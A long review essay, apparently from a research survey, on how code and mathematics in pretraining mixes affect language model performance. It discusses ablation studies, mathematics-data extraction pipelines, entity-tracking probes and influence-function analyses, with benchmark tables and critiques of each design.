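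The model trained without pure code could still program. With 5 billion parameters, it solved 25 percent of HumanEval problems, compared with 49 percent when the mix included pure code. It could learn programming from the mixed domain, and the refill gave it more of that text. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding program files to a mix that already contains a lot of code with explanations.

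### How large the losses in mathematics are

That table gives only relative changes, and scores on the harder tests are low. The appendix also gives absolute scores for four other pairs of models. Two pairs are smaller mixtures of experts, with 32 and 16 experts per layer, and two are dense models. The table below shows some of the results for the dense models, in percent. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 problems from MATH, and ARC-Challenge is the harder set of ARC science questions.

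| Test | 5B with pure code | 5B without | 1B with pure code | 1B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 22.8 | 25.6 |
| GSM8K | 64.6 | 63.1 | 27.0 | 29.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.6 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 18.0 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 62.8 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.3 | 61.0 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| MMLU | 52.0 | 53.8 | 33.9 | 39.5 |

The loss on MATH appeared again in all four pairs, with the model with pure code scoring 2.8 to 7.4 points lower on MATH-500. But the loss on OlympiadBench, which was 47.16 percent in the main experiment, became a gain for the model with pure code in all four pairs. On Minerva-Math, the mixtures of experts and the dense models showed opposite effects.

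Much of this inconsistency probably comes from the small number of problems in the tests. The Minerva-Math scores are consistent with a test of 272 problems, so the gap between 13.6 and 9.9 percent for the 32-expert pair is only ten problems, even though it is a relative loss of 27 percent.

A plain average of the listed mathematics scores is 0.9 to 2.1 points lower with pure code, depending on the pair. That is a relative loss of about 3 to 6 percent, much less than the 14.38 percent in the main experiment. The average is lower in all four pairs, so the overall loss is unlikely to be only noise.

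But pure code may not cause the loss. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a proportional increase in the rest of the data, so the model without pure code trained on more mathematics. If code made up 10 to 30 percent of the mix, the range they describe as usual, this would have increased mathematics by 11 to 43 percent. Such a model would probably do better on competition problems even if pure code did not harm mathematical ability.

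Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their results as the effect of substituting one kind of text for another, and they write in their appendix that giving code more of the budget hurts mathematics by leaving less room for it. This is useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but it does not show that learning to program makes a model worse at mathematics. To test that, the researchers could have replaced the code with web pages and kept the number of mathematics tokens constant.

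### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the designs. Where it lists two replacements, the researchers ran both versions.

| Study | Text removed | Replacement | Main tests outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | The Pile's code and mathematics | None | Question answering |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Program files and markup | Web pages, books, papers and Wikipedia | Common sense, reading and factual questions |
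| Petty and colleagues | GitHub program files | Web pages from C4, or none | Logical formulas, arithmetic and varied language tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Program files without comments | All other domains, including mathematics and mixed code and text | Mathematics, common sense and knowledge |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the definition of code. They point out that the Cohere researchers counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code, although much of this material comes from web pages and contains knowledge about other subjects. Zhao and colleagues would put such text in their mixed domain. Such text made up 20 percent of the code data for the Cohere model that was first trained only on code, so comparing that model with the text-only one partly measures the value of mixed text.

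The Cohere results give this argument some support. In one experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained models only on code. Replacing 15 percent of the program files with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks improved reasoning by 6.3 percent, and replacing 20 percent with markup improved it by 2.8 percent. But a model trained only on program files would probably benefit from almost any ordinary language, so these gains are weak evidence about a normal mix.

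Another of their results fits the argument less well. Replacing 10 percent of the program files with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions raised reasoning performance by 9 percent, more than either kind of mixed text did. Good program files may therefore help more than average ones, but removing all pure code cannot show this difference.

The definition of code doesn't explain the results on arithmetic either. Petty and colleagues used program files from GitHub, with comments but without a separate collection of notebooks or forum pages, and code still improved arithmetic. A more likely explanation is the text that code replaced. Their ordinary text was C4, whose rule against curly brackets had removed many pages with formulas, and they had no mathematics domain. Program files may have been one of the better sources of numbers and symbols in that mix. In Zhao and colleagues'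 experiment, some of the text that code replaced was mathematics. Code can help with mathematics when it replaces general web pages and hurt when it replaces text better suited to the task.

The results also depend on the tests used. Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning score includes no mathematics, and MATH is a poor measure of common sense. Where the tests overlap, the results disagree only slightly. Pure code lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.2 points in the dense model with 5 billion parameters, while the best Cohere recipe with code was 0.8 points ahead on 11 tests after its final stage. Both differences are small enough that a few more training runs could change them.

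Later work shows that such an average can easily mislead. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixes that contained 25, 35 or 45 percent code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag and PIQA but higher on SIQA, which asks about social situations, and on CommonsenseQA. All four test common sense, so the apparent effect of code on common sense depends on which of them a researcher includes.

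Fan and colleagues also tuned their models on instructions to see which differences between the mixes would last. The ranking of the mixes on HellaSwag barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 at both model sizes. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the correlation for the smaller models was −0.31, so scores from before tuning did not help identify the mix that would do best afterward. The same problem could affect any study that tests models only after pretraining.

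Every mix they tested contained at least 25 percent code, so the experiment does not replicate the earlier ones. As code increased, the share of web pages also fell from 65 to 25 percent, while the share of Wikipedia, papers and similar sources tripled. A lower HellaSwag score could therefore be due to fewer web pages. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes existing models to test which features of code help reasoning, so it cannot show what happens when pretraining contains no code.

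Model size could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Models with around 400 million parameters solve almost no competition problems, whatever the training mix, so studies of models that small could not have found the loss on MATH. Among Zhao and colleagues' dense models, removing pure code improved MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores more at 1 billion parameters than at 5 billion. If the benefit kept shrinking with size, a much larger model might lose very little general knowledge by including code. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all of these models trained on a small fraction of the tokens developers now use.

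The studies agree most about factual knowledge, which tends to suffer when code takes up a large share of a fixed training budget. It is harder to say whether code improves reasoning, because no study separates the effects of program files from those of mixed code and text while also controlling what replaces them. That would require training four models: one on both kinds of code, one on each kind alone, and one on neither. Researchers would have to replace any omitted code with the same web text, hold the mathematics data constant, and test all four models before and after instruction tuning.

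## What happens when mathematics is removed?

Zhao and colleagues also trained models without the mathematics domain. The contents of a mathematics domain depend heavily on how developers collect it, because ordinary web extraction often destroys formulas.

### Finding pages and preserving formulas

A web page can store a formula as LaTeX, as MathML (a markup language for mathematics), as a picture, or as input for a script that draws it in the browser. Common Crawl often lacks the scripts and stylesheets needed to display it. Extractors such as trafilatura and resiliparse may then drop the formula or scramble it, leaving a derivation without its equations. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, describe a pipeline that Nvidia built to avoid this:

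1. Find the pages. Less than 1 percent of Common Crawl is mathematical, and the researchers found that classifiers fast enough to scan all of it were too inaccurate. They instead took the addresses listed in four earlier datasets (OpenWebMath, InfiMM-WebMath, FineMath and MegaMath) and retrieved the original HTML of about 230 million pages.
2. Convert each page to text with Lynx, a text-only browser. Lynx follows the page's layout, so it keeps formulas and the indentation of code, but also menus and headers.
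3. Have Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, delete the menus, rewrite every formula in LaTeX and correct typing errors.
4. Score the pages with FineMath's quality classifier, which favors mathematical reasoning at middle- and high-school level. Pages that score at least 3 out of 5 make up a dataset of 133 billion tokens, and those that score at least 4 make up 52 billion.
5. Remove near-duplicates with MinHash, using 20 groups of 13 numbers. This catches about 68 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, so it is more lenient than FineWeb's version, which catches about 92 percent.
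6. Compare numerical representations of each document with those of benchmark questions and answers, and delete close matches. This can catch reworded questions, but it removed less than 0.002 percent of the documents.

*MegaMath* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive approach that converts MathML and similar formats to LaTeX inside the HTML before an ordinary extractor runs. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) explains that a first pass with resiliparse finds candidate pages, and a second with trafilatura extracts them more carefully. Classifiers can still let junk through. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a document in one part of MegaMath that scored 0.9997 out of 1 for mathematics, although it goes on for pages repeating the same few sentences about an online integral calculator.

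Each run in the comparison continued training the same partly trained model, which had 8 billion parameters, with a different mathematics dataset making up 30 percent of the mix. The table shows scores after 300 billion tokens. MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with stricter tests.

| Mathematics dataset | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 34.2 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 37.6 |
| MegaMath-Web | 31.6 | 78.2 | 53.1 | 38.9 |
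| FineMath-3+ | 34.6 | 79.5 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 56.2 | 43.5 |

The new dataset leads by 9.6 points on MATH but by only 0.6 on GSM8K, whose problems consist mostly of words and plain numbers. One would expect this difference if better formulas caused the gain.

The paper also highlights a gain of 14.3 points on MBPP+, but this is relative to FineMath, which scored higher on MBPP itself. The 2-point gain over the best alternative on HumanEval is probably a better guide. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the improvement in programming to code in the mathematics pages. About 4.3 million of the 101 million documents contain code snippets, which earlier extractors often lost or garbled.

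Mathematics and code data overlap. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model whose main mathematics corpus includes program files in 11 languages, selected for their relevance to mathematical reasoning, logic puzzles and scientific computing, so removing that corpus would also remove code.

### Removing the mathematics domain

Zhao and colleagues' mathematics domain contains formulas, proofs, derivations and problems with solutions. This material comes from arXiv, educational sites and synthetic data. When they removed it, they replaced it with more text from all the other domains, as in their code experiment.

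Including mathematics raised scores on two competitive programming tests, Codeforces by 37.11 percent and LiveCodeBench by 11.26 percent. It lowered scores by 2.94 percent on HellaSwag, 6.12 percent on MBPP and 17.30 percent on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short program does with a given input. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mathematics helps with programming contests but competes with tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning.

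These are relative changes for the main model. The appendix gives scores for four other sets of models, and the table shows some of the dense models' scores as percentages.

| Test | 5B with mathematics | 5B without | 1B with mathematics | 1B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38.0 | 11.6 | 22.8 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 64.6 | 44.3 | 27.0 | 11.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| CruxEval | 35.9 | 34.9 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
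| LiveCodeBench | 8.5 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 63.0 | 47.4 | 49.0 |
| MMLU | 52.0 | 52.3 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

Removing mathematics lowered the unweighted average of the mathematics scores by 13 to 16 points, or 37 to 53 percent, across the four sets. Removing pure code changed the same average by at most about 2 points.

The effects on programming are much less certain. Zhao and colleagues write that the other models show the same qualitative pattern, but CruxEval scores are higher with mathematics in all four sets, which is the opposite of the main result. LiveCodeBench scores are lower with mathematics in three of the four. These scores are consistent with a test of 612 problems. If so, each difference is only four or five problems. On Codeforces, mathematics helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to the other two. The MBPP scores are hard to use because some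 figures in the appendix appear to be in the wrong columns.

The small loss on HellaSwag recurs in all four sets, but removing code raised the score by about as much as removing mathematics did. Both changes probably helped by making room for more web pages and books, which suit this test better. That would explain the gain without supposing that mathematics interferes with common sense.

Like the code ablation, this experiment can't show whether the removed text is harmful in itself. The models trained without mathematics were trained on more code, which could explain why they score higher on programming if they do. A higher score for the models trained with mathematics would be stronger evidence of transfer, because they were trained on less code.

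The models trained without the mathematics domain also had some mathematics in their training data. Web pages and books contain arithmetic, and the mixed code and text includes worked problems in mathematics, finance and science. The larger dense model still solved 44 percent of GSM8K problems. The experiment therefore measures the value of a dedicated mathematics collection, much as the code ablation measured the value of standalone programs.

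### Choosing mathematics that looks like code

Zhao and colleagues then kept the mathematics domain's weight fixed but replaced part of its text with what they call cognitive scaffolds, samples with the reasoning written out in steps, including subgoals, separate cases and checks. This comparison is cleaner because the amounts of code, web text and mathematics stay the same.

Mathematics scores rose by 17.56 percent on average. They rose by 23.17 percent on MATH, 30.05 percent on CollegeMath and 47.78 percent on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29 percent on GSM8K and 2 percent on CMath. Programming scores fell by about 1 percent. The OlympiadBench figure deserves the least weight because the effect of pure code on that benchmark reversed in all four sets of models in the appendix.

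To find the samples, the researchers trained a fastText classifier to distinguish code from prose, using 200,000 pieces of code as positive examples and 200,000 pieces of web text as negative ones. They had filtered the web text to remove anything with indented blocks, programming keywords or other signs of code. They then ran the classifier on the mathematics domain and kept the samples that scored above a threshold, reasoning that a well-organized derivation resembles a program in its layout, even if it contains no program.

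On validation data, 99.98 percent of the samples the classifier selected were code. This measures how well it recognizes code, but not how well it finds mathematical texts with good reasoning, because nobody had labeled which texts those were. The published rates also imply that about nine-tenths of the validation samples were code, which makes high precision easy to achieve.

Statistics that Zhao and colleagues computed afterward show how the selected samples differ from the original mathematics text:

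| Feature | Original mathematics | Selected samples |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol density | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Average derivation steps | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.54 |
| Text length | 531 | 2,821 |

The selected samples are more than five times as long as the original text but have only 31 percent more steps, or about a quarter as many for their length. The largest difference by far is in indentation. The classifier may have picked out long documents, neatly formatted textbook solutions or synthetic answers with numbered steps rather than careful reasoning. Any of these could help on hard problems.

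The researchers checked a sample by hand and found no leftover code, which makes it less likely that the gain came from programs hidden in the mathematics. To test the other explanations, they could have replaced the same amount of text with random samples of equal length, or with samples chosen by an ordinary quality classifier. They also tried only one replacement ratio and acknowledge that using more such text might not help further. The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of mathematics matters, but weaker evidence that visible reasoning steps are the reason.

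### Llemma and DeepSeekMath

Two older projects tested other choices. Their models are now of historical interest, but developers still cite their findings about code and research papers.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Llemma in 2023. It built the model by further training Code Llama, Meta's programming model, on Proof-Pile II, which has 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers, 15 billion of mathematical web pages and 11 billion of mathematical code. Llemma did much better than Code Llama on the MATH benchmark. It scored no better overall on problems whose solutions overlapped with its training text, so memorization probably doesn't explain the improvement. But EleutherAI's announcement gives no results for a matching model that started from Llama 2, so it doesn't show whether starting from a code model helped.

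Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *DeepSeekMath* and also built a larger collection of mathematical web pages, totaling 120 billion tokens. They trained a fastText classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath and 500,000 ordinary pages, then used it to search Common Crawl. When the classifier selected more than 10 percent of a site's pages, they looked through the site by hand for mathematical sections, added the missed pages to the training examples and retrained the classifier. They stopped after four rounds, when they already had nearly 98 percent of the pages it selected.

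The test of code started with a general model with 1.3 billion parameters. Every run trained it on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, but the runs differed in what other text came before or alongside the mathematics. The last two columns show scores when the model could answer by writing a Python program.

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
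| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 400B tokens of general text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| 400B tokens of code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| 400B tokens of code mixed with mathematics | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

Training on code before mathematics gave better results than training first on the same amount of general text. Shao and colleagues conclude that code improves reasoning, at least in mathematics. When the model could not use Python, however, the advantage was only 2.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. Training on general text before mathematics lowered the GSM8K score by 1.4 points compared with training on mathematics alone, so chance could account for part of code's small advantage. As one would expect, the benefit is clearer when the model can write programs.

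Mixing code and mathematics in one stage lowered both scores without Python. This is useful evidence on whether code competes with mathematics, because every run had the same amount of mathematics. The loss therefore can't come from a smaller mathematics budget, which is the main weakness of Zhao and colleagues' code ablation. Shao and colleagues suggest that such a small model lacks the capacity to learn both at once. The order of training may also matter, since the other runs ended with only mathematics, while the mixed run's last stage was 27 percent mathematics. However, the code-first model got worse at coding when it then trained on mathematics alone, with its HumanEval score falling from 25.0 to 12.2 percent.

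Mathematics also raised the small model's MMLU score from 24.5 to 32.3 percent, whereas 400 billion tokens of general text raised it only to 25.9. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, adding mathematics hardly changed the MMLU score. The results may differ because the small model started out guessing, since 24.5 percent is about what chance gives on four-option questions. Some of its gain could come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

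### Do research papers help?

More than half of Proof-Pile II consists of arXiv papers, but Shao and colleagues found almost no benefit from training on arXiv papers. They trained the small model on either MathPile, which is mostly arXiv papers, or a cleaned copy of arXiv's LaTeX files. Its GSM8K scores stayed between 2.7 and 3.3 percent, compared with 2.9 before the training. The MATH score of a code model with 7 billion parameters fell slightly, from 12.5 percent to 11.5 with MathPile and 11.1 with the LaTeX files.

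*MathCoder2* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with another small code model. Training on MathPile raised its MATH score from 4.8 to 5.3 percent, while training on OpenWebMath raised it to 9.4 percent. Papers often leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, whereas school and college problems require a model to write them out.

Shao and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. They trained on papers alone, used fairly small models and did not test tasks such as explaining a formal proof in ordinary language. Repetition may also have hurt the small model, which was trained on about 17 passes through MathPile. They still gave arXiv papers 10 percent of the final mix for their 7-billion-parameter model.

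Irrelevant text in the web datasets seems to add little. When Lu and colleagues had a language model remove off-topic pages from OpenWebMath, the dataset shrank from 12.9 to 4.8 billion tokens. The MATH score fell only from 9.4 to 9.0 percent, and GSM8K rose from 11.2 to 11.4.

They also generated text that pairs a reasoning step with a short Python program that carries it out. They ran each program and kept it only if it produced the expected result. Adding these pairs to their other data gave 17.8 percent on MATH and 25.5 percent on GSM8K. The scores were 17.0 and 22.0 with the same steps and programs in separate documents, and 14.6 and 22.1 with the programs alone. This supports the idea that explanation around code is valuable, although the gain from pairing is small on MATH.

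Lu and colleagues trained a model on their full dataset of 19.2 billion tokens, starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, as Llemma did. They list that version at 6.7 percent on MATH. Llemma reached 18.0 percent after 200 billion tokens, while their model reached 28.8 percent after three passes through the new dataset, or about 58 billion tokens. Better mathematics text thus made up for much less training, though a far stronger language model had written some of that text.

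### Rewriting mathematics and code

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite existing datasets. They built SwallowMath from pages in FineMath's highest-scoring subset. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct removed leftover headers and dates, restored missing context, and rewrote the solutions as concise, step-by-step explanations.

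They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion more tokens, just under 5 percent of which were mathematics. Replacing the original pages with the rewritten ones raised the GSM8K score by 12.4 points and the MATH score by 7.6. The total number of tokens and the share of mathematics stayed the same, so changing a small part of the mix had a large effect on both scores.

SwallowCode applies the same approach to Python files, in four stages:

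1. Discard files that don't compile, about 10 percent of the total.
2. Discard files that score below 7 out of 10 in an automatic style check, which removes another third.
3. Rewrite the rest with clear names, comments and a consistent style. This raised HumanEval and a stricter version of it by 7 to 9 points.
4. Rewrite them again so that each file runs by itself, uses an efficient method and does something instructive. This added another 5 to 6 points.

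The two filtering stages added only 1 or 2 points. The finished dataset beat Stack-Edu, a filtered collection of educational code, by 17 points on HumanEval, but the style rewriting lowered the MBPP score by about 10 points. Fujii and colleagues found that the model had learned to use tidy function names that did not match those in MBPP's tests, and they dropped the benchmark from their evaluation. Their explanation is reasonable, but a programmer who needs a particular function name would have the same problem.

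Neither experiment shows that the original pages contained everything the trained model learned, because a language model adds some of its own knowledge when it fills in missing steps or replaces a slow algorithm. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may reflect the rewriting model's preferences. The kind of text it writes also affects the score. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on text that a similar model had simply been asked to improve gave 15.7 percent on MATH, about two points less than training on the pairs of steps and programs.

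### Mathematics in recent models

Developers now often combine these methods. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (2026) describes UltraData-Math, which converts pages to a uniform LaTeX format before a language model generates new text from them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that three additions to pretraining each improved scores on mathematics benchmarks: mathematical web pages, augmented versions of those pages and synthetic solutions to problems. These tests support adding mathematical data to improve mathematical ability, but they don't establish its effect on programming or common sense.

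*Limite 1B* (2026) goes to the other extreme and keeps non-mathematical text to a minimum. It trains its base model on 236 billion tokens, mainly problems with solutions and other mathematical material. The corpus is meant to preserve some variety of language so that the model can understand questions worded in different styles. It includes filtered web pages, about 40 percent of which are synthetic rewrites.

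## What in code and mathematics carries over to other tasks?

Researchers have proposed that training on code or mathematics can help with other tasks because the text is strictly structured, gives models practice at tracking changing states, contains examples of procedures, or is cleaner than the average web page. They have also looked inside models for signs of competition between domains, which might explain why this training sometimes hurts performance on other tasks.

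### Strict structure

Programs have a strict grammar of nested blocks, brackets and indentation, and a model that learns to predict them might get better at producing any answer that has nested parts. This would fit Petty and colleagues' finding that code helped most when the answer was a logical formula.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* tests the idea by damaging code in different ways. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, solve programming tasks in ten languages, which gave them 120,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They then made 13 altered versions of the dataset, in two groups:

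- Structural changes remove all spaces and line breaks, or turn the program into pseudocode, a flowchart, a numbered list of steps in prose, or code in an invented language.
- Semantic changes replace variable names with placeholders, replace keywords such as "if" with nonsense or foreign words, or delete, shuffle, improve or falsify the comments.

They fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each version. They ran 3,331 experiments, including tests of single programming languages and of different amounts of code. Nearly every change lowered scores, and structural changes lowered them more than semantic ones, especially on mathematics and programming. Even models trained on code with deliberately misleading comments often remained competitive.

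The way the researchers grouped the changes weakens their conclusion. They count pseudocode and flowcharts as structural damage, but models trained on these formats often did as well as or better than models trained on the original code, except at writing programs. Both formats keep the program's logic visible but drop its exact syntax. The numbered steps in prose generally gave the worst results, so a visible logical layout may matter more than a formal grammar. Removing all spaces also changes more than structure, because it turns "for char in text" into "forcharintext", which destroys the words along with the layout.

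These are also fine-tuning experiments on models that had already seen plenty of code, so the new examples may have brought out existing skills instead of creating them. The benefit for ordinary language was modest. The researchers compared four versions of each of 14 models: one without fine-tuning, one tuned on code, one tuned on ordinary instructions and one tuned on half of each. One of the two versions tuned with code did best on 64 percent of the language tasks, compared with the 50 percent expected if all four were equally good. On mathematics and understanding code, the figure was 86 percent.

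Pretraining on artificial data provides some evidence that structure can help even without the content of real code. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models first trained on sequences that simple algorithms generate, with no real programs or prose. Specific types of sequence improved particular algorithmic skills, which suggests that the benefit depends on the type of structure.

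### Tracking changing states

A program changes the values of its variables as it runs, so predicting its later lines can require knowing the current values. Following a recipe or a story also requires keeping track of changes. In 2023, two researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 models could keep track of objects as a text described changes to them, while GPT-3 apparently could not, and they suspected that training on code was the reason.

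In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this with descriptions of seven boxes and up to 12 changes to their contents. The table shows a shorter example with three boxes.

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 2 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting contents | car | bag, machine | bottle, map |
| Remove the car from Box 0. | nothing | bag, machine | bottle, map |
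| Put the plane into Box 0. | plane | bag, machine | bottle, map |
| Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2. | plane | bag, machine, map | bottle |

The model reads the starting contents and the changes, then must state what each box contains. Kim and colleagues scored untouched boxes separately because a model can get those right by copying the first sentence. The original Llama model with 7 billion parameters correctly stated the contents of 98 percent of untouched boxes but only 4 percent of changed ones.

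The researchers compared released models with versions trained further on code. For boxes whose contents had changed, Code Llama consistently beat Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's code model beat its general one. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma. When a box's contents had changed several times, neither the original nor the code-trained version of these two models did better than guessing at random among the objects mentioned with that box.

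Further training on mathematics made little difference. At 34 billion parameters, for example, Llemma scored 47.9 percent on changed boxes, compared with 45.5 percent for Code Llama, the model it started from. This suggests that formal text in general is not enough, but some of the other mathematics models had trained on far less additional data than the code models.

Some of the gain could come from longer training, as with other pairs of released models. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and DeepSeek's code model on 2 trillion more than its general one. The box test is also unusually artificial. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with under 1 billion parameters can track entities in naturalistic stories better than people can.

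Later work casts doubt on the explanation, but not on the gain. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how Code Llama with 13 billion parameters solves the boxes task. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside the model just before it answers. The probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with almost 90 percent accuracy (chance is about 50 percent). But their accuracy was less than 30 percent when predicting which box each mentioned object was in (chance is about 12 percent).

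The model therefore seems to collect the relevant mentions all at once when the question arrives, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes or working through the changes to one box in order, layer by layer. It handles a removal by marking the object as something not to name, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they confirmed in tests.

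If training on code had taught Code Llama to update variables one step at a time, as a computer does when it runs a program, the probes should have found intermediate states. The training may instead have improved the model's ability to look up which names belong together. Tang and colleagues did not run the same analysis on Llama 2, so they cannot say what the extra code changed. Their probes could also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

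### How influence functions work

Code and mathematics also contain many worked examples of how to solve a type of problem. To find out whether a model uses them, researchers need to know which documents shaped an answer. The direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but nobody can do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

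1. Take a question and the model's answer. Compute the gradient of the loss on that answer, which tells how a small change in each parameter would make the answer more or less probable.
2. Compute the same kind of gradient for a training document.
3. Adjust for curvature, which describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when a parameter moves. If it rises sharply, the rest of the data holds that parameter in place, and a single document can hardly move it.
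4. Multiply the adjusted gradients, parameter by parameter, and add up the results. A positive score means that training on the document made the answer more probable, and a negative score means that it made the answer less probable.
5. Repeat this for every document and rank them.

As a formula, the score is

*g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

where each *g* is a gradient and *H* is the matrix of curvatures. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with gradients of (2, −1) for the answer and (3, 2) for the document, and separate curvatures of 1 and 4. The score would be 2 × 3 ÷ 1 − 1 × 2 ÷ 4 = 5.5. Training on the document helps through the first parameter and hurts slightly through the second. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

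### Worked procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

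A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

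The documents that most influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. The researchers found code or mathematics for calculating a slope in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One document contained a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. A page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. This is good evidence that the models learned a general method from such documents, at least for simple mathematics.

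Code ranked prominently. Stack Exchange pages were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents as in the training data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. Other code was about twice as common as expected among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents, but only half as common as expected for factual questions. The high figures for Stack Exchange fit the idea that explanation around code matters, but the site also covers mathematics and other subjects, and its question-and-answer format resembles the test.

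However, code was also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the model's answer less probable. The models usually answered these questions correctly, so some code must have made correct answers less probable. The sources at the two ends of the ranking were almost identical. Code therefore strongly influences reasoning answers in both directions, and its prominence doesn't show that its overall effect is positive. Ruis and colleagues don't establish which kinds of code help and which hurt.

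Code and Stack Exchange were also overrepresented for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Some of code's influence may therefore come from superficial features, such as numbers and symbols. The same documents tended to help with many of the reasoning questions, but this pattern was mostly absent for the control questions, so the evidence that procedures carry over is stronger than the evidence that code in particular does.

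*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics and code. Mathematics examples helped most with mathematics, but code examples helped too, and mathematics examples also helped with code. The study looked only at positive influence, so it could not have found code with a negative influence, as Ruis and colleagues did.

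These findings depend on how accurate the scores are. Ruis and colleagues checked theirs by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions. Retraining without the 2,000 examples scored as most helpful gave 38 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent after removing 2,000 at random. The scores did identify examples that mattered, but this test, too, used fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The method also leaves out the attention layers, where a model combines information from different parts of a text. The 2.5 billion tokens were only a small sample of the pretraining data.

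Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested influence functions on pretraining with small models. They trained a second model without any sentences containing a certain feature, such as reflexive pronouns like "himself", to see which abilities depended on those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the same sentences. The high-scoring text was relevant on average, but it did not always contain the feature. A program that calculates slopes could therefore rank highly because of something else it has in common with the question.

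In the fine-tuning experiments on altered code, a numbered list of steps in prose was generally less useful than pseudocode, even though it preserves the procedure. If procedures are what carries over, the way a document presents them seems to matter too.

### Cleaner text

Zhao and colleagues mention in passing a simpler possibility, that code is usually less noisy than web text and has a higher average quality. Adding code might then help partly because it replaces bad web pages. In the Cohere experiments, a small amount of verified synthetic code improved reasoning. This result fits the explanation, but verified code differs from ordinary code in other ways besides being cleaner.

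Zhao and colleagues also note that training on code often ends with a lower loss. A lower loss is weak evidence of quality, because a file that repeats one line a thousand times also has a very low loss.

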